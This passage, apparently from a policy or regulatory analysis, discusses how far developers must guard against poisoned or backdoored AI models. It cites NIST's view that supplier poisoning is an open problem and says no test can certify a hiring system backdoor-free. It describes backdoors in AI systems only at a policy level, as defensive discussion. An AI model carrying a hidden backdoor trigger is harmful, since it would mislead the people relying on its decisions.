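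The words "where appropriate" make it debatable how much a developer has to do. NIST's guidance is voluntary and doesn't settle this either. It describes protection against poisoned models from suppliers as a "critical open problem" and notes that most backdoor defences were designed for image classifiers with fixed triggers. A regulator could reasonably require the maker of a hiring system to record where its data came from and to test for poisoning, but no current test could certify that the system has no backdoor.
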